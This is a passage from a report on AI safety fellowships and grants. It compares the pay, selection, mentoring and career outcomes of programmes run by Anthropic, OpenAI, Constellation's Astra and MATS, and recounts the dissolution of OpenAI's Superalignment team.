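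Anthropic's reasoning fits what employers told MATS about their shortage of people who can lead others. A former professor or founder has usually managed a team, so each one a lab or nonprofit hires might soon supervise several newcomers. In the short run, though, residents also need mentoring, which leaves Anthropic's researchers less time for fellows.

Good judgement is less certain to carry over from one field to another. Knowing which problems in condensed matter physics are worth a year's work depends partly on knowing condensed matter physics. Anthropic points out that many senior AI researchers, including many of its own, began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. These examples show that people can make the change, but they leave out those who tried and failed, and many of the successful ones presumably moved when there was less to learn. Anthropic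 also cites the Fellows Program as proof that newcomers can contribute quickly. But its fellows passed demanding programming tests and had several months for their projects, whereas a professor on a six-week placement may barely have time to finish the reading.

### Philosophers, economists and lawyers

Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship is closer to a residency than to the company's other fellowships. Scholars will work full-time alongside Anthropic's research teams from 12 January to 8 May 2027, by default in San Francisco. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000, and an outside company will formally employ the scholars. Applicants need a finished or nearly finished doctorate in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or equivalent research experience. They must already use Claude in their daily work.

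Fellows will look for important open problems in their subjects and use Claude to make progress on them. They will also design evaluations and reinforcement learning environments. An economist, for instance, might write modelling problems with known answers, which Anthropic could use to test how good Claude is at economics. If Anthropic also trains Claude on these problems, the economist will have helped to make the product better at the subject.

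Anthropic's other sample projects are similar. A cognitive scientist might write tasks in experimental design, and a policy scholar might draft cost-benefit exercises with a marking scheme. Most of this is product development, or at least work on capabilities. It may be valuable, and good tests of Claude's legal reasoning could help lawyers judge when not to rely on it. But bad legal advice from a chatbot is much less serious than the harms that safety researchers mainly try to prevent.

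Some projects would have a better claim to be safety research. A philosopher might build difficult cases that call for moral judgement, which could reveal how a model behaves when its instructions give no clear answer. Anthropic also counts AI safety among the subjects whose questions have no single checkable answer, and a model that reasoned well about such questions might help safety researchers. Whether a fellow does safety research will therefore depend on the project. Applicants must be excited about AI's potential to reason well about hard questions in their field, but the stated requirements don't include an interest in safety.

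### Does the pay draw professors away from universities?

A professor who moves to a lab no longer supervises doctoral students, and AI safety already has too few university groups. Residencies could worsen this shortage by offering academics far more than most universities pay. Anthropic lists professors first among the people it wants as residents. *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* (Crawford, 2026) shared the company's call for scholars with readers of The Faculty Lounge, a blog for legal academics.

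No published figures seem to show how many professors have left their universities after a residency, and Anthropic does not say how many residents it will take. The immediate loss to safety research is probably small, because the residency is for people moving into AI safety. A typical professor on it would have been training physicists or statisticians, so their departure would be a loss to those fields. Independent safety research would suffer most from losing professors who already run safety groups, but they hardly need a residency to get a job at a lab. They could apply for a permanent post with a salary similar to the residency's, plus shares, and that pay would tempt them even without the residency.

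Each programme's timetable also affects who can take part. A professor could fit a six-week or three-month residency into a summer. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship takes up most of the American spring term, and Anthropic planned to make its offers by 20 November, less than two months before the start. Few professors can drop their teaching at such short notice. People finishing a doctorate can leave more easily, so this fellowship may draw more future professors than current ones away from universities.

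A residency could also increase the amount of safety research at universities. If a mathematician spent a summer at Anthropic and then took on two doctoral students in interpretability, the independent field would gain two trainees and a supervisor, and supervisors are what it lacks most. Google's residents showed that time at a company can lead people towards universities, but they were mostly early in their careers and had no professorship to give up. A returning professor would also lose access to any internal models and computing the project had relied on. Anthropic is asking for people who want to "transition to full-time work" on AI, which suggests it is not looking for professors who plan to return to teaching after a summer.

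The MATS residency is an alternative for academics who want to leave teaching without joining a lab. According to Larkin, it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, sets no fixed limit on computing and takes up to 30 people a year. One of its three tracks can lead to founding an organisation. The highest MATS rate is $65,000 a year less than the lowest rate at Anthropic.

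## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI launched the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants programme in December 2023 and made 50 awards. A professor with a grant can stay at the university and take on students, whereas a residency requires time away. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme five months after the launch and does not seem to have held a second round.

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's word for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Developers commonly align today's models using human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* argued that this may not work for superhuman systems. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, people can't reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. OpenAI thought superhuman systems could arrive within ten years. In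 July 2023 it had set up a Superalignment team to prepare for them, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI launched the grants with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It did not say how they split the cost, and Schmidt may have paid half or more. OpenAI moved some of the money into the grants from an abandoned plan for prizes. Collin Burns, a member of the team, had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in a talk that month, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023).

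Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. These projects were to last one to two years, according to a funding notice from the University of Technology Sydney. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The stipend was generous for a doctoral student, but only slightly more than Anthropic now pays a fellow for four months. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the research money directly to students, not through their universities, so that students could decide how to use it.

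OpenAI named three main research directions. One was interpretability, including a possible AI "lie detector". Another was scalable oversight, which here meant using AI systems to help people check other AI systems' work. The third, weak-to-strong generalization, came from the Superalignment team's own research. OpenAI also welcomed work on honesty, robustness, evaluation methods, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

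Weak-to-strong generalization concerns what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so OpenAI used a small model to supervise a large one. Its *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), published on the same day as the call for grants, reported that supervision from a GPT-2-level model could bring out most of GPT-4's abilities. The large model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 and solved hard problems that its supervisor had got wrong. The accompanying paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), presents the technique as one way to align the first model able to automate alignment research. OpenAI was thus inviting outsiders to work on part of its own plan, although they could also propose other projects.

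Recipients only had to send a brief email about their progress every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI also planned office hours with its researchers and invited recipients to join them on Slack. A one- or two-year project would produce four to eight progress emails, so unless a recipient was very active on Slack, OpenAI would learn much less about them as a possible employee than Anthropic learns about its fellows.

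Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". Leopold Aschenbrenner seems to have been the programme's main champion. OpenAI listed him first among the announcement's 18 contributors, and on his website, For Our Posterity, he wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support.

OpenAI accepted applications until 18 February 2024 and promised a reply within four weeks. It asked for short, concrete applications and expected a lot of them. According to Clayton, writing for the University of Virginia's engineering school, OpenAI received 2,700 applications and funded 50. Meeting the four-week deadline would have meant assessing about 135 every working day. That speed suited applicants who could not wait months, but it left little time to examine each idea. This may have hurt unknown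 researchers with unusual proposals most, because hurried reviewers are more likely to rely on a familiar name or university.

### Who received the money

If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on 50 awards, the average was $200,000. If one of those awards was $2 million, the other 49 averaged about $163,000, not much more than a student fellowship. Most recipients therefore probably got enough to fund one or two researchers, but not a new research group.

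The acceptance rate of 1.9 per cent is close to that of Anthropic's autumn 2025 fellowship. Funding all 2,700 applications at the $100,000 minimum would have cost $270 million. Many applications were probably weak, since OpenAI had made it easy to apply. But if just one in ten deserved the minimum grant, funding them would have cost $27 million, nearly three times what OpenAI and Schmidt had to spend.

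OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of recipients or a report on what they achieved. University announcements and acknowledgements in papers identify a few recipients, including two research groups and a researcher with links to Stanford.

One of the groups is at the University of Virginia, where Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, received $200,000. He planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data, and how training should change as human knowledge grows. He also wanted to compare human-made and AI-generated training data. The project fits OpenAI's interest in weak supervision well, since a person supervising a superhuman model would often give it wrong or inconsistent labels. Better ways to learn from messy data would also make ordinary models more capable, and Meng described his aims as going "beyond advancing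 AI capabilities", which suggests that they included it.

The other group is at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* names Philip Torr, a professor of engineering, as the principal investigator, working with Christian Schroeder de Witt and the computer scientist Ani Calinescu. The grant was to fund research by Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student whose planned interpretability work was the core of the proposal. Oxford did not disclose the amount.

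In the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the third recipient, identified only by the initials RS, thanks Stanford Data Science and OpenAI's Superalignment programme for support. Governance was not among the directions OpenAI had named, so RS was presumably free to do other work alongside the funded project.

These three cases are a poor guide to the other awards because universities like to publicise prestigious grants, whereas someone working alone has no press office and a nonprofit may not want to draw attention to money from a lab. It is also hard to tell from them how many newcomers OpenAI attracted. Torr's group was already working on AI safety, and Oxford's announcement does not describe Venhoff's background.

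### From the grant to published research

Neither Meng's university nor OpenAI seems to have reported the results of his project. Venhoff's work is easier to track because he has published regularly on interpretability.

In October 2024 the four members of the Oxford team published *SAGE*, a method for testing sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into "features" that researchers hope correspond to concepts people can understand. Researchers usually have no list of correct features to compare the results with. The Oxford team built an approximate one from simple tasks in which they already knew what information the model needed, such as which of two names should complete a sentence.

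They then tried to change a model's answer by editing its features. On the name task, edits based on their answer key worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Edits using publicly available autoencoders often failed, in some cases even after 16 edits. Results were better on a different task with a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, where 16 edits changed the answer correctly in 40 to 50 per cent of cases. These findings are useful to other safety researchers, who might otherwise trust an autoencoder because its features look plausible. But the paper came out a month before Oxford announced the grant, so Venhoff may have done much of the work without OpenAI's money.

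Venhoff then turned to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three small models derived from DeepSeek's R1. They recorded each model's internal activity when it was backtracking (giving up one approach to try another) and subtracted its average activity to get a "steering vector" for backtracking. Adding this vector to the model's activity made it backtrack more often, and subtracting it made it backtrack less. They could control expressions of uncertainty in the same way. They used GPT-4o to label these behaviours, and it sometimes labelled them incorrectly.

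A later paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), tests whether reasoning models acquire new skills in training or learn when to use skills they already have. The researchers built hybrids in which an ordinary model wrote the text, and a reasoning model trained from it determined when to apply a steering vector and which one to use. If the hybrid did nearly as well as the reasoning model, the ordinary model must already have had most of the necessary skills.

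For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the ordinary and the reasoning model on three sets of mathematics problems. On one of these sets, the largest ordinary model in this group solved 69.5 per cent of the problems, its hybrid 95.5 per cent and the reasoning model 97.2 per cent. For reasoning models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the hybrids closed only 11 per cent of the gap, perhaps because these models had learned new skills or because the steering vectors failed to capture skills they already had.

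Venhoff conceived the main ideas of this study, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its stated benefits include more efficient development of reasoning models. That is not a safety goal, but the same method might show what alignment training changes inside a model. ML Anthology also lists a 2026 paper by Venhoff on a defence against images containing misleading text.

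Venhoff stayed in interpretability and at Oxford until at least mid-2026, and he does not appear to have joined a lab. By that measure, the grant did what a supporter of independent research would hope, but he also had other help. The ICML paper lists MATS as his second affiliation, and two of his co-authors on both reasoning papers, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, are known for their interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In the acknowledgements, Venhoff and colleagues thank MATS for supporting the research and do not mention OpenAI. The grant may still have covered Venhoff's living costs, but it is impossible to tell how much of his output depended on it.

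### OpenAI dissolves the team

The Superalignment team broke up soon after OpenAI was due to choose the grant recipients. Aschenbrenner left first, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had fired him over an alleged leak. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune cited a Bloomberg report on 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Quartz reported that the company had confirmed this to Wired. OpenAI said its other research groups would absorb the work.

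OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. On 21 May, Fortune reported that the team had never received it. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risks seriously. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a company can close a team and continue its research elsewhere. But OpenAI's assurance that the work would continue was hard to trust after it had failed to provide the promised computing power.

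Others left over the summer, and Burns had gone by late August, according to Fortune. At least four of the 18 people credited on the grants announcement had therefore left within nine months of it, including both heads of the team and the programme's apparent champion. Recipients who had hoped for advice from these researchers could no longer get it through OpenAI.

The grant money seems to have been more secure than the advice. The University of Virginia announced Meng's grant on 18 September 2024, according to a repost of its press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024). Oxford followed on 13 November, six months after the team ended and about eight months after OpenAI had promised its decisions. Both universities wrote as if the projects were about to begin. The delay could reflect slow contracts, slow press offices or a late decision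 by OpenAI. Whatever the cause, neither university is likely to have announced a grant it expected OpenAI to cancel.

There is no public record of whether OpenAI paid all 50 grants in full, and no recipient appears to have complained publicly of missing payments. There is also no sign that OpenAI renewed the grants. It had written that it hoped to continue the student fellowship "if this goes well", but it never said how the first year had gone. OpenAI described the Safety Fellowship it announced in April 2026 as a new pilot programme, not a continuation of the earlier one.

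Both funders have continued to support outside research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, runs its own AI safety programme for academics. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* describes two of the programme's projects. Kang's project tests how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, and OpenAI provides access to its models for this work.

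### What one round can do for a university group

A grant of $200,000 would cover the fellowship's stipend of $75,000 a year for two years and eight months, with nothing left for computing or the university's overheads. In practice it might support one doctoral student for about two years. A doctorate at Oxford usually takes three or four years, so a supervisor using such a grant to take on a student must find other funding for the rest. A one-off grant is even less suited to hiring permanent staff or starting a centre, because those costs continue after the money runs out.

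Such a grant can still be very useful to a group that already has a supervisor and a promising student. The Oxford proposal centred on Venhoff's own ideas, and the grant allowed him to pursue them under two supervisors at the university, without moving to California or fitting his research to a mentor's list of projects. Meng was an assistant professor, and at that stage even a small grant can determine whether a new line of research starts. If he trained a student in alignment, that student could later supervise others.

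The programme was small relative to the field. If each of the 50 awards paid for one additional researcher for a year, the programme added 50 years of work, or between 1.25 and 2.5 per cent of what the field does in a year, based on Kidd's estimate of its size. The actual addition was probably smaller, because some recipients would have done similar research anyway. Larger projects could have paid for more than one person, but the average grant would have covered little more than one.

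How much a group depended on the Superalignment team varied with what it studied. Venhoff's papers used models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2, Gemma and the smaller versions of R1, so he could continue this work after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. Repeating the weak-to-strong experiment on GPT-4 itself would have required OpenAI's cooperation, because the model's weights are not public. For such a project, losing a contact at OpenAI could be as damaging as losing the grant.

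Every recipient was most vulnerable when it came to renewal. A university can hold a company to a signed contract but can't make it offer another one, and the people at OpenAI most likely to argue for a second round had left before many of the first projects could have produced results. A group that had hired a student because OpenAI hoped to continue the grants would have had to look for a new funder within a year or two. Because OpenAI ran the programme, further support depended on its priorities, even though part of the money came from outside the company. Schmidt's involvement might have protected recipients if he had funded them through a separate body with its own staff and a budget for later rounds.

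## The OpenAI Safety Fellowship and the Astra Fellowship

In April 2026, almost two years after dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers. Fellows can work at the Berkeley offices of Constellation, a nonprofit research centre that also hosts Anthropic's safety fellows. Constellation runs its own fellowship, Astra, which starts and ends on the same dates as OpenAI's. OpenAI's fellows have mentors from a frontier lab, whereas Astra now relies on mentors from nonprofits, grantmakers and other outside organisations.

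### What Constellation is and who funds it

Constellation started as an office that Redwood Research ran in Berkeley. By June 2023 people from roughly 20 organisations were using it, including some staff of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that awarded Constellation $3 million that month. Constellation then became a separate nonprofit. Redwood transferred $4.3 million in grant money and other assets to it, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of Constellation's 2023 tax filing.

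Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Constellation's largest known funder. It gave $3.2 million for running costs, according to its *Constellation General Support*. In June 2024 it added two grants totalling $16.75 million, which Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* describes as support for research, workshops, residencies and fellowships. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

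The grants total almost $23 million, but Constellation's revenue for 2023 and 2024 together was $18.6 million, according to Lucidodata's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, so some of the money probably arrived later. Even so, Constellation must have depended heavily on one donor. It also earned about $1.1 million from services in 2023, which may include desk fees. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have disclosed what it pays Constellation to help run its fellowship.

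### What a host supplies

Most obviously, Constellation gives fellows a place to work among other safety researchers. It reports more than 300 visitors a week, and fellows can eat with them, attend weekly seminars and join workshops or tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. According to *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, Teal's copy of a Constellation job advert, people who share the space come from nonprofits, universities, companies and governments.

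Such contact can lead to research. Constellation's *Network & Research* credits the space with papers whose authors would not otherwise have met. It features the subliminal learning study by Anthropic's fellows among its publications, but doesn't identify which papers began with a meeting there. Some of the researchers would probably have met anyway, since the field is small and many of its members live near Berkeley.

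Constellation also handles much of the administration. It says that one team supports the Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI fellows. For Astra, the team's research managers meet each fellow weekly, in addition to the fellow's meetings with a mentor. A research manager can help plan a project or resolve a problem with a supervisor, which leaves the mentor more time for research. This is a sensible response to the shortage of senior supervisors, because a good manager does not have to be a leading researcher.

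Astra fellows get help with visas and with finding a job after the fellowship. Those who want to start an organisation can get advice on hiring, fundraising and accounts. Constellation also runs an incubator that gives new organisations four months of funding, according to Constellation's *Programs*. OpenAI has not said whether its fellows can use the job service or the incubator.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

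The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and will end on 5 February 2027. OpenAI described it as a pilot to "support independent safety and alignment research and develop the next generation of talent". Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

Applicants could come from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy research or human-computer interaction. OpenAI valued research ability and technical judgement over particular qualifications, and it required references. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July, which gave successful applicants at least seven weeks to leave a job or arrange a move before the fellowship began.

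The OpenAI Safety Fellowship covers a broader range of topics than OpenAI's Superalignment grants did. Its priorities include ethics, privacy, robustness, safety evaluation, severe misuse and "agentic oversight", the supervision of AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Much of this work concerns harms that existing models could cause. Interpretability, a main direction of the grants, is not listed, although OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

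Fellows lack internal access, which limits some of this research. They can use OpenAI's API, which lets outside programmers send requests to its models, to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or whether a second model notices. But the API doesn't show a model's internal activity, so interpretability research requires another company's downloadable model. Fellows also can't examine how OpenAI monitors its staff's use of unreleased models.

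OpenAI left the details of pay to its application form. Secondary reports put the stipend at $3,850 a week and the computing budget at about $15,000 a month, the same as at Anthropic, but OpenAI's announcement confirms neither figure. If the reported stipend is right, a fellow will earn about $80,000 over the placement.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the number of fellows or their names. Constellation lists two OpenAI researchers, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, as Astra Fellowship mentors who take part through OpenAI's own programme. There may be others. The first cohort has not finished, so nobody can yet calculate a conversion rate or say how many fellows will stay in the independent field.

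### The dispute over the timing

OpenAI posted the announcement on social media at 12:12 pm on 6 April, a few hours after the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into the company's treatment of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams. They also reported that, in its US tax filings, OpenAI had deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities.

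Farrow and Marantz had asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. A company representative asked what they meant and added, "That's not, like, a thing." Farrow drew attention on social media to the fellowship's timing. When The Next Web published its article, OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims.

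OpenAI must have planned the fellowship before that morning, because it had already arranged workspace with Constellation. The fellowship's dates and application deadline were also the same as Astra's, which Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, lists as 14 September to 5 February with a deadline of 3 May. OpenAI and Constellation had presumably planned the schedule together. But OpenAI also knew that the New Yorker was working on an article, because the magazine's reporters had contacted it. It could have chosen to announce an existing plan on the day when good news about safety was most useful, though there is no public evidence that it did.

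The more serious criticism is that outside fellows cannot do the work of internal safety teams. The Next Web pointed out that the programme directs outside researchers to safety questions without restoring the teams OpenAI had dismantled. After disbanding its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026, after 16 months, it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor.

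A fellow with API credits can find a flaw in a released model, but an employee can find it before release and argue for a delay. Employees can also study how training produced the flaw and test a different method. Five months is a short time for such work, even with full access. The fellowship would be a poor substitute for the teams OpenAI lost, if OpenAI were relying on it as one.

OpenAI's stated purpose for the fellowship was to support independent research and train people. It never said the fellowship would replace its internal safety work, and it still had its own safety staff in 2026, including the fellowship's mentors. The fellowship should therefore be judged mainly on what the fellows publish and where they work afterwards. It is little evidence of how strong OpenAI's internal safety work is.

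OpenAI fired three safety researchers a few weeks after its Safety Fellowship began. A mentor who fears being fired may steer a fellow away from a project that could embarrass the company, though nobody has reported such a case among the fellows.

Access remained in dispute that autumn. Sam Altman said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate the safety of OpenAI's systems. The resulting pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026). The pilot is separate from the fellowship, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders at least recognised that some kinds of outside scrutiny require more than public models.

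### The Astra Fellowship

Constellation ran the first Astra cohort in Berkeley for about three months in early 2024. The cohort that started in January 2026 also had a three-month core, followed by an extension of up to three months. For autumn 2026, Constellation chose a single placement of about five months.

Astra pays $8,400 a month, or about $40,000 over the autumn placement. This is well above what MATS pays but half of what Anthropic pays its safety fellows. If the reported OpenAI stipend is correct, an OpenAI fellow in the same office earns twice as much as an Astra fellow. The computing budgets are similar to Anthropic's, at up to $15,000 a month for each Astra fellow doing experiments, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

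Unlike Anthropic's programme, Astra supports visas for foreign researchers, including the J-1 exchange visa, and some forms of work permission for people on US student visas. Fellows normally work in Berkeley, but British fellows can work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers. Constellation rarely allows other remote work.

The fellowship has two streams. In the empirical stream, fellows run machine learning experiments on subjects such as control and evaluation. Applicants need to program well in Python and know the basics of machine learning and AI safety. They complete a coding test, work tests and an interview. Mentors and their organisations pitch projects to the fellows at the start of the programme, much as Anthropic's mentors do.

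The strategy and governance stream is for people who study how governments, companies and others should prepare for advanced AI. Mentors have more influence on selection here, because applicants go through mentor-specific screening, such as a writing sample or a work test. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, a small number of fellows can work without a mentor on a question it considers exceptionally important. Possible topics include how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

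Astra does not require experience in AI safety, but its strategy stream is not really for newcomers. Constellation planned to fill it with experienced safety professionals, junior ones who had perhaps finished a programme such as MATS, and mid-career people from other fields who had already had meaningful contact with AI safety. Constellation encourages applicants to either stream to include a referee from its network if they can. This gives selectors a reference they can trust, but it favours people who already know someone in Berkeley. Many strategy fellows would probably have stayed in the field without Astra, so a high placement rate for that stream would be weak evidence that it brings new people into the field.

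### Who mentors Astra's fellows

Constellation lists 45 mentors, 11 for the empirical stream and 34 for strategy and governance. Only three of them work at frontier labs, and all three take part through their employer's own fellowship.

| Employer | Mentors listed | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 13 | Strategy and governance |
| Redwood Research | 5 | Empirical |
| Safe AI Forum | 5 | Strategy and governance |
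| AI Futures Project | 4 | Strategy and governance |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 3 | Strategy and governance |
| OpenAI | 2, through its own fellowship | Empirical |
| Truthful AI | 2 | Empirical |
| RAND | 2 | Strategy and governance |
| Acorn | 2 | Strategy and governance |
| Anthropic | 1, through its own fellowship | Empirical |
| Five other organisations and one independent researcher | 6 | 1 empirical, 5 strategy and governance |

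Lab staff used to mentor Astra fellows. Henry Sleight, for example, was an Astra fellow under Anthropic's Ethan Perez and now works at Constellation. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic have their own fellowships at Constellation, their researchers can supervise people there without going through Astra. This makes Astra a clearer route into the independent field than it was in 2024. It also means someone who wants a lab mentor has to apply to a lab-funded programme or to another, such as MATS.

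Coefficient Giving, Astra's main donor, employs 13 of the 34 strategy mentors and funds many of the nonprofits where fellows might later work. Impressing one of these mentors could lead to a job or a useful contact when applying for a grant, but a fellow whose research criticises Coefficient Giving's spending may have more to lose. Keeping lab staff out of a programme does not remove this sort of pressure.

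### Where Astra's fellows went

Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. The employers it gives as examples are three frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), two nonprofits (Redwood and METR, which tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities) and two government bodies (the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation).

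Constellation does not give the size of the cohort or the number of fellows who went to each type of employer. The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that the first fellows stayed in safety research, but it does not show how many joined labs and how many work in the independent field.

The date of the figure is also unclear. Constellation used it in its calls for both 2026 cohorts, although the programme's first cohort had finished in 2024. *Astra fellowship apply by May 3rd*, a forum post for the autumn round, words it slightly differently: 80 per cent of the cohort "landed" full-time safety jobs after the programme. That wording does not show how many still had those jobs two years later. Constellation does not seem to have published results for the cohort that began in January 2026, some of whose members may have continued until June.

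Former fellows whom Constellation names give a little more detail:

| Type of employer | Former Astra fellows named by Constellation |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (AI Futures Project), Michael Chen (METR), Aryan Bhatt (Redwood), Henry Sleight (Constellation) |
| Government | Martin Soto (UK AI Security Institute) |
| AI company | Felix Binder (Meta) |

Five of the seven work at nonprofits, but the seven are not a random sample. Constellation quotes most of them to promote its programmes, and it may prefer to quote people who founded something or stayed nearby. The table does show how the programme can help the independent field. Bhatt joined Redwood after working with his mentor there, and he now leads a team and mentors Astra fellows, in a field that is short of supervisors.

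During the first cohort, Lifland and Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. They began writing a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might surpass people within a few years, and the three then helped found the AI Futures Project. As this case shows, fellows with a mentor from a lab don't always go on to work there. The project is also a new employer for safety researchers, an effect not included in a count of the fellows' own jobs.

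Fellows doing empirical research have published an independent evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, according to Constellation. The model's developer, Moonshot, released its weights, so the fellows could test it without a lab's permission.

### Does a nonprofit host change where fellows work?

| | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI | Constellation, largely from donations |
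| Who selects | OpenAI, while Constellation answers applicants' questions | Constellation, with screening for individual mentors in the strategy stream |
| Who supervises | OpenAI researchers | Mentors from outside frontier labs |
| Where fellows work | Berkeley or remotely | Berkeley, or London for British fellows; rarely elsewhere |
| Career results | None yet | Over 80% of the first cohort in full-time safety jobs |

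A lab can hire fellows who are hosted by a nonprofit. Constellation has worked with Anthropic's safety fellows, and Anthropic has hired over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts. Without a similar group who worked in Anthropic's own offices, we can't know whether that arrangement would have led to a higher rate.

The mentor's employer probably affects where a fellow goes on to work more than the host does, since employers prefer people they have already worked with. Constellation tells Astra applicants that many fellows will probably join one of the participating organisations. Chen worked with METR, a nonprofit, during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. An OpenAI fellow could join OpenAI in the same way.

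A host can still weaken the lab's advantage. A fellow who spends five months at Constellation meets people from dozens of organisations, and some of them will hear about the fellow's project at lunch or in a talk. By February, a nonprofit may know enough about an OpenAI fellow to make an offer. According to Constellation, Alex Mallen, who took part in its separate programme for established researchers, doubts that he would otherwise have joined Redwood so soon, if at all. Fellows who work remotely will have fewer of these chances.

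But labs can also recruit at Constellation. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says conversations there shaped his views and gave him a network that has helped his career. An Astra fellow with a mentor at Redwood might meet Marks's colleagues and join Anthropic instead. Contact with many employers makes a fellow less dependent on one mentor, but it doesn't necessarily make a job in the independent field more likely.

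The cohorts that finish on 5 February 2027 could provide better evidence. OpenAI's fellows and Astra's empirical fellows will have spent the same months on similar research, many of them in the same building, but with mentors from different kinds of employer. People who want to work at OpenAI were presumably more likely to apply for its fellowship, but Constellation could allow for some of that difference by recording which programmes each person applied to and where they hoped to work. It supports both groups, so it is well placed to ask them the same questions a year later and publish the answers by type of employer.

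## MATS and its mentors from the labs

Some MATS fellows have mentors from frontier labs, and others have mentors from nonprofits, universities or governments. All receive the same stipend, and they often work in the same office. More than 600 people have taken part since late 2021. MATS reports that three-quarters of its former fellows now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but it does not seem to have published how many work at the labs.

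### From 17 mentors to 100

MATS was once called SERI MATS, which stood for Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Its co-founder Ryan Kidd had done alignment research for the initiative. Until 2024, a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was the programme's legal and financial home. MATS is now an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London.

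The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows, and MATS had named 17 mentors when it opened applications. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the program planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer. The number of fellows per mentor fell from almost four to just over one, though several mentors may share a project. In a field short of supervisors, adding about 80 mentors may matter as much as adding about 60 fellows.

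In autumn 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year and added two tracks, one on biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations or run programmes. Its other tracks cover machine learning experiments, theory, forecasting, policy and computer security. The experimental track, which MATS calls "empirical", is the largest, and most of the lab mentors described below work in it.

### Donors provide the money and labs provide staff

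MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations for 2025 that add up to about $20.9 million, more than three times the 2024 total. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the main donors to Constellation, gave 96 per cent of it. Most of the rest came from BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work.

No frontier lab appears among the cash donors. Instead, labs have given computing credits and subscriptions, which MATS values at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. Together these are worth little more than 1 per cent of the cash MATS received in 2025 alone. The labs' main contribution is their researchers' time, which has no dollar value in the accounts.

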